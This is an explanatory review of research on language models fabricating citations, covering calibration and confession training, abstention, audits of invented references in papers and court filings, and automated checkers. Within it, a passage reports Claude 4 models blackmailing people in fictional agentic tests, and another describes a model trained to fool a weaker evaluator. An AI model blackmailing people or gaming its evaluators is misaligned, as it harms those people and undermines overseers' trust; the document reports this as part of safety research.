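A model can also learn to attach a confidence figure to its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the usual reward for a correct answer with a penalty for misstated confidence. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = a − (q − a)²

The penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The second term disappears only when the model states its true probability, as these examples show:

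| Stated confidence | Average reward when the true chance is 30% | Average reward when the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.40 | 0.60 |

An honest model scores p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under that penalty, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could score zero by giving an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, so training would favor deliberately wrong answers in such cases.

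Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that came with a set of paragraphs, sometimes removing the ones that contained the answer. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 0.37. Adding the penalty reduced the error to 0.03 and left accuracy almost the same, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0 without it.

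On six other sets of questions, including obscure trivia, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the penalty. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to new subjects, but an error of 0.21 is still large for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

A model can also be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62 percent of the time could state 62 percent confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated. The trained model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on its training task with an AUC of only 0.69.

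This reward also doesn't teach a model to leave anything out. Because p² is never negative, a page number with a 3 percent chance of being right still earns 0.0009, slightly more than omitting it would. The model would learn to print the page number and state 3 percent confidence. A program would then have to hide the page number, or a reader would have to notice the low confidence, which would be lost as soon as someone copied the citation into a brief.

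### Confessing afterwards

Some training teaches a model to add a report about its answer without changing the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, when prompted by a system message. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

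In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without counting reliably, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement. The bracketed numbers resemble a fabricated citation because both are small formal details that make an answer look checked.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If the model broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. The tests covered other faults besides hallucinations, so 4.4 percent isn't an error rate for citations.

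OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore of limited use against invented sources, because a model could report its doubt about a docket number but wouldn't report a false reference it was confident in. The method also doesn't stop the fabrication, so a lawyer who never asks for the report would still get the fake case.

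Confessions may be more useful where the evaluators are weak. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with rewards from a weaker model that it could fool. Its answers got worse as judged by a stronger evaluator, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model was scoring them. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting a fault is easier than constructing a false account that survives inspection. Citations would be a good test of this, since evaluators often reward references without looking them up.

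### From trivia to citations and forms

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" to a trivia question may still make up a citation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual training examples, cites earlier findings that models struggle to apply trained abstention in new domains and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

Training on more varied tasks seems to help. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes probes that decide whether a model should answer, without changing the model itself. A probe trained on a single task wrongly abstained on 26.9 percent of questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Training on two tasks, with the same total number of examples, reduced this to 9.9 percent.

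Internal signals of truth may not carry over to citations either. Naboulsi trained a probe on Tülu 3 8B's activations for 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.947 but scored 0.434 on real and fabricated citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from other questions. The activations therefore contain information about whether citations are fake, but the general probe did not detect it. Training a model to abstain when it would otherwise state a false fact might leave its citations unchanged. The model was small and compressed, and Naboulsi could not run the planned test on a larger one.

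Usman points out that earlier research on abstention, including R-Tuning, a method that trains models to say "I don't know", collected answers in free text and did not test whether the output format affects abstention. GPT-5.5's answers about the social media posts suggest that it does. Developers who train models to abstain also need forms with escape values, because a model that refuses to fill in a form produces output that other software can't read.

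Anthropic met a similar problem with a different behavior. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests where the model acted on its own with software tools. Nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and it worked for chat but did not carry over to these tests.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, each with a response that resisted the temptation, reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the values behind the decision, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well with far less text, and it also improved behavior on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, adding descriptions of tools to the training chats also helped,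 even though Claude had no use for the tools.

If the lesson extends to fabrication, developers should explain in training why invented sources do harm, and should include briefs, reference lists and forms. This is only an analogy, because a model doesn't need facts it lacks to resist blackmail. A model can learn why fake cases are harmful and still fail to detect that it has written one.

Researchers disagree about how well such training generalizes. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The best methods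 also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A model can avoid deception and flattery without learning new facts, so these faults may be easier to train away than fabrication.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for a biomedical reference in the test by Topaz and colleagues, so at least one released model abstains on citations. But we can't tell from that test which part of its training was responsible. It would be much more informative to compare one model before and after it is trained to admit what it doesn't know, using the same questions in prose, as citations and on forms.

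### Leaving single fields blank

An assistant can abstain on just part of a request. If it remembers an article's title and first author but not its identifier, it could give the first two and leave out the identifier. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns −3, which shows why grading each field separately would encourage such partial answers. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

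| Field | Chance of being right | Average score if the model prints it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 90% | 1.5 |
| First author | 90% | 1.5 |
| Year | 80% | 1.0 |
| Coauthors | 30% | −1.5 |
| Identifier | 5% | −2.75 |

Printing every field of the reference averages −0.25 points, while printing only the title, first author and year averages 4 points. If a grader instead marks the reference correct only when every field is right, the chance of success is about 1 percent, assuming the fields are independent. The model's best policy is then to refuse, so the user doesn't get the title and author, which would probably have been enough to find the article.

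No published experiment seems to have trained a model to leave out uncertain fields of a citation. The closest evidence comes from longer texts. Kang and colleagues trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, with a reward that added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. Because checking every fact during training was too slow, they used reward models to predict the scores.

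The reward models also scored claims they had no basis for judging. One learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which included true facts unfamiliar to the reward model, and it went on to overrate unfamiliar claims. Another learned from answers by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. The unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so it learned to give such claims low scores. The table shows the share of facts that were true after each kind of training.

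| Task | Example answers only | With the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | With the reward model trained on Llama 2's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plot summaries | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

For the obscure television show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on example answers described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the more cautious reward described a series of short films featuring puppets, which was vaguer but closer to the truth. Across the test, the cautious model gave at least as many true facts as the other model and far fewer false ones. The detail it left out was mostly invented, so readers lost little from the vagueness.

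A reward model for citations could fail in the same way. If it learns from correct references to works it has never encountered, it may learn to approve any well-formed reference it can't check.

Kang and colleagues note that writing partial example answers for long texts is expensive, because someone has to remove the unfamiliar details and keep the rest. Citations should be easier, since a program could test which fields a model recalls and delete the others from the training answer. Citation conventions already allow some omissions, such as using "et al." in an author list. But a model might have to learn to omit each field separately, because probes for errors in one field of a reference worked poorly on the others.

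Some systems already decide field by field whether to answer. *The MODA General Attribute Suite* (2026) tests a model that describes clothes in photographs, judging whether each field applies before filling it in. When the researchers made it fill in every field, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.63 to 0.27. On the fields that human annotators had filled in, the score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70, so the loss came from fields the annotators had left blank. They had left many fields blank without recording that the attribute was absent, so the model may have learned their habits instead of when a value is missing.

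An assistant with a search tool can look up the missing field instead of leaving it out. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent to find the paper that belongs at a given point in a text. The agent can only answer with a paper it has retrieved from an academic index, so it can't cite a nonexistent one, though it can still pick the wrong one. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards research reports for the share of citations that lead to a retrieved source. A report with no citations scores zero on this measure, which gives the model an incentive to cite something even when its search has found little of use. Separate rewards for whether the sources support the claims have to offset that incentive.

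## Court filings, research tools and published papers

People have put their names to fabricated references in journal articles, court filings and official documents. Fabricated scholarly references are the easiest to count, because a program can look up each cited title in large indexes that list most published papers.

### Invented references in scholarly papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for titles that match no known work. (They are a different team from those behind the date-window test and *SciArena*.) A search of two open indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then set aside entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. Correcting badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54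 percent. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and accepted those with a clear record or several papers citing the same title.

Some genuine references fail all these checks, so Zhao and colleagues did not call any single unmatched reference a fabrication. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use:

invented references ≈ N × (u − u₀)

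The number of invented references in a given period can be estimated by counting the references that match nothing in the indexes and subtracting the number expected from ordinary errors and gaps in the indexes. For example, suppose 0.9 percent of a million references match nothing, and 0.5 percent is normal. About 4,000 of the references are then invented, but this method can't identify which ones.

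The unmatched share was stable until late 2022, rose in 2023, and rose fastest from mid-2024. The table shows the estimated share of invented references in August 2025.

| Collection | Papers checked | References | Invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21 |
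| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91 |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed biomedical articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025. Their data stopped in August, so the estimate assumes that the trend continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only a tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result. However, the method ignores references that give a real title with the wrong authors, an error that was common in recall tests.

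Language models are probably the main cause of the increase in unmatched references, though other changes, such as authors citing more obscure material, could also cause an increase. The fields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers.

Most papers with invented references have only one or two among dozens of real ones, so they look normal. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match no known publication rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match none rose by only 0.1 points. We would expect this pattern if authors ask a model for a few extra references and paste them in unchecked.

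Less experienced authors include more unmatched references. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained them had published 62.1 percent fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on similar papers without them. In PubMed Central, the gap was 27.4 percent. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of unmatched references. A newcomer is less likely to notice that a cited paper in their field does not exist, and a small team has fewer people who might notice.

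Invented references also tend to credit prominent researchers. The names in them were 22.2 percent less likely than usual to belong to anyone with a matching publication record. When a name did belong to a real researcher, that person had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than the people credited in comparable genuine references. Prominent names occur more often in training text, which makes them more likely guesses, much as Llama 2 repeatedly named Justice Story. Authors may also be more willing to keep a reference when they recognize the name on it.

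### What moderators and journals miss

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear, although they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in these were inventions, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Careless references therefore go along with other faults that moderators do notice. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references got through.

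Peer review removed few of the rest. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because the sample may include real works missing from the indexes, which editors would have no reason to delete. Invented references were most common in the lowest tenth of journals by impact and least common in the highest tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear trend.

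Several smaller audits have covered computer science conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported more than 50 hallucinations at ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Sakai and colleagues identified about 300 affected papers at the ACL conferences on language processing. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in about 1 percent of conference papers. Their audit is a more useful measure of frequency because they also reported the number of papers checked.

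These rates are far below those in recall tests, where even recent models invented about a third of the biomedical references requested. The two rates measure different things, since most references in a published paper probably came from the authors' own reading or from a search engine, and authors delete some of the references that models invent.

### Court records

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The entries include warnings as well as punishments.

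Charlotin labels the errors by type, such as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and by subject, such as case law or exhibits. For Mata v. Avianca he lists ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, so the errors have included misuse of real cases as well as invented ones from the start.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. For 466 of the 587, the entry lists the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified", so the database can't be used to compare models.

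The number of cases worldwide may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doubts that hallucinations are a major problem for the courts.

Part of the decline probably reflects a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 729 entries between 17 May and 10 October, but the quarterly figures imply only about 600 decisions in that period, so Charlotin must still have been adding older ones. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise too. If the decline is real, it happened while AI use was increasing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

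In a controlled test for *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its volume and page. The rate fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025.

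These rates are much lower than those Dahl and colleagues measured when they asked GPT-4 for the citations of named cases. One reason may be that a model drafting its own document can use cases whose citations it can reproduce. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a judge can have more to check even when the error rate is lower, and the cases are harder to find.

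Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucinated filings are growing steadily and that the problem won't correct itself. Their graph shows a cumulative total, which can't go down, and they wrote before Charlotin's latest figures came out. They also didn't test any models from 2026, so their experiment can't show whether Charlotin is right about the recent improvement.

### How fabrications come to light

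In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service in England decided to continue a case against a boy over an alleged offense at the age of 11. Her written reasons cited a 2024 appeal, *R v J*, three times, with the correct abbreviation for the Court of Appeal's criminal division and the number 3529. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the service disclosed this internal record on 7 October, and that the boy's lawyers then checked the citation and found that the appeal did not exist.

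The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian law newspaper Закон і Бізнес. The High Court judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer shown during an ordinary internet search. If so, she got the fabricated citation without opening a chatbot. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that it was the second time the service had put a fictitious case before the court.

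In a Delaware federal case, the court itself discovered false authorities in a brief and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that after being caught citing fake cases, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

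### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues divide the errors in court filings into five types. They inserted the page-number example below in a test, and the other examples come from real filings.

| Type | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | An index of cases |
| Mismatched name | A Westlaw number cited for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | An index of cases |
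| Wrong page | Page 511 cited for a passage on page 514 | The opinion with its printed page numbers |
| Misquotation | A sentence about courts' power to punish bad faith, absent from the Supreme Court decision cited | The text of the opinion |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin* cited for a rule about proving defamation that the opinion does not discuss | The text, and an understanding of it |

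Nonexistent cases and invented quotations are fabrications. A case name that doesn't match its citation is usually a fabrication too, because no case with that name exists at the cited location. A citation is misgrounded if it misrepresents what the source says.

A lawyer trying to fix a fabrication can turn it into a misgrounded citation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the real decisions he cited. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use it. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

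Lawyers used a similar tactic in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case. They deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that the cases had been cited to support. This edit made the brief harder to check but no more accurate. According to Vaquill, the court called it a cover-up.

### What search changes

Many assistants and nearly all commercial legal products now search for documents before answering, and the model writes from what the search returns. It can then copy a volume number or web address instead of recalling it. This should prevent most fabrications if the model uses the results.

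In an early test of legal products, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues put legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its sources did not support it, so these figures can't be compared directly with fabrication rates. The products have changed since, but lawyers still get into trouble with them. Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 American entries in Charlotin's database that name a product sold to lawyers. In one of these cases, from April 2026, the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

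General assistants with search still invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they called the link stale, meaning the page had existed but gone offline. Otherwise they called it hallucinated. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" links may have pointed to real pages.

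| System | Links tested | Stale (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 5.2 | 13.3 |

Stale links are a sign of real searching, because search indexes go out of date and a model that copies addresses from one will sometimes copy a dead one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave no stale links, and all their dead links were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models were not taking their addresses from search results. However, the evidence is limited because each model gave few links, and only 18 to 34 of them failed.

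When Rao and colleagues combined their results, deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, hallucinated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for ordinary search assistants. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and most of the hallucinated ones. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search assistants, so the difference reflects one product more than research agents in general.

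Like a citation, a web address has a fixed format with parts to fill in. The domain is often familiar, and the rest follows the site's own pattern, such as a date and a shortened headline. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent working through many pages blends these patterns into addresses that look right but don't lead to a page.

Invented addresses are also easy to remove. When the team gave three newer models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also gives a figure of 1.8 percent for GPT-5.1's hallucinated links after revision, which conflicts with the 0.6 percent for all its dead links, but either figure is a large improvement. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question with the tool, compared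 with 46 in the main test. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

A working link shows only that the page exists. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research audited 1,826 citations that Perplexity, a search assistant, gave for facts about technology companies. In 34.7 percent of cases, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited. That total combines two very different faults, and some of the pages that would not open may have been fine, since many publishers block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7 percent worked.

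As search improves, errors move from invented sources to misgrounded ones, which exist but don't support the claim. This happens because search supplies the correct name, number and address, and simple tools can confirm them. The connection between the source and the claim has no standard form to copy, and no index lists which claims a document supports. Zhao and colleagues think that misgrounded citations already outnumber invented ones in scientific papers. No count on the same scale confirms this, because someone has to read the sources.

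### Why these records cannot show which formats models prefer

A fabrication appears in Charlotin's database only if a user requested or accepted it and kept it in the filing, an opponent or judge checked it, the court wrote about it, and Charlotin found the decision. Each step favors some kinds of fabrication over others. For example, users keep the convincing ones, and opponents check authorities that matter to the outcome. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He has said that these may be a small part of the total, because many lower-court rulings are never published.

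Precise formats are also easier to prove false. If a brief cites a volume and page, a clerk can look them up and find another case there. If it says only that "several courts have held" something, it is hard to show that no such courts exist. Suppose a model writes 100 invented full citations and 100 equally baseless vague remarks, and courts expose 30 of the citations and 2 of the remarks. Judging by the exposed cases, the model would seem to produce invented citations fifteen times as often as vague remarks, when it produced equal numbers of each.

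The audit by Zhao and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it covered every paper in a collection, not just those that had drawn complaints. But the papers still contain only what their authors chose to keep. Reference lists also require a title and authors for each entry, so the format was set before any model was involved.

The same limits apply to trends. A drop in recorded fake cases could mean that models invent fewer, that lawyers delete more before filing, or that judges write about fewer of them. Determining which is true would require the models' original answers, including the ones users threw away.

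### Checking one reference

Suppose an assistant claims that no language model can ever stop hallucinating. In support, it cites "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", a 2024 paper it attributes to Kalai, Nachum and Vempala, and gives a DOI.

The first step in checking a citation is to look up the DOI and see which paper it leads to. If it leads nowhere, or to an unrelated paper, the DOI is wrong, but the cited paper may still exist, so the next step is to search for the exact title. For a court case, the equivalent of looking up the DOI is to look up the volume and page and see which decision begins there.

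The next step is to compare the whole record with the reference. The title and year are right, but the paper has only two authors, Kalai and Vempala. Nachum worked with them on the 2025 paper about why language models hallucinate, so the assistant has merged two author lists. Someone who compared only the title and first author would have missed this common kind of error. For a court case, the fields to compare are the parties' names, the court and the year.

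The last step is to read the part of the source that should support the claim. Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models, so their paper doesn't show that all language models must hallucinate. The reference needs one author removed, and the sentence that cites it needs rewriting.

### What automated checkers do well

Programs are good at looking up identifiers and names. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested this by inserting errors of all five types into excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and adding case summaries that language models had written. In an early run, GPT-5 with search tools caught all of the nonexistent citations and 97.1 percent of the mismatched names. It also found more than ten slips by human lawyers, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

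The paper's later results cover all five types together. Recall here is the share of errors found, and precision is the share of warnings that were justified.

| Checker | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search, in Claude Code | 62.8 | 76.1 |

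GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 gave far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Based on these results, a court could not rely on a checker alone.

Many false alarms come from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of American opinions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 searched elsewhere and wrongly flagged 25.0 percent. Commercial services cover more cases, but people representing themselves often can't afford them. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there said that confirming a case takes only "a simple search".

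False alarms matter more when fakes are rare. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the first title search failed for 4.9 percent of references. If that failure rate also held for PubMed Central, where about 0.27 percent of references were fabricated, only about one in eighteen failed searches would involve a fabricated reference. A journal could use such a search to decide which references to ask authors about, but not to accuse anyone.

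A lookup can also make a fake source seem real. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. The fake "Varghese" opinion caused the same problem in legal databases. According to UNC Law Library, the databases removed the opinion's text, added disclaimers and kept it only as an image, which a text search won't find.

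Legal checkers are weakest at verifying page numbers. GPT-5 found 52.8 percent of the wrong ones, largely because free copies of opinions often lack the printed page numbers. It did better where it could read the text, finding 95.2 percent of misquotations and 83.2 percent of misrepresented content. Those figures may overstate its ability, because the researchers created many of the errors by changing a few words in a correct sentence. A lawyer's misleading summary can be harder to detect, since each phrase may have some basis in the opinion.

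A newer benchmark, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), makes this last step harder. Its 3,396 claims about court decisions include some that the decision neither supports nor contradicts, such as a plausible prison term that the decision never mentions. A checker has to notice that the detail is missing and can't rely on knowing what such decisions usually say.
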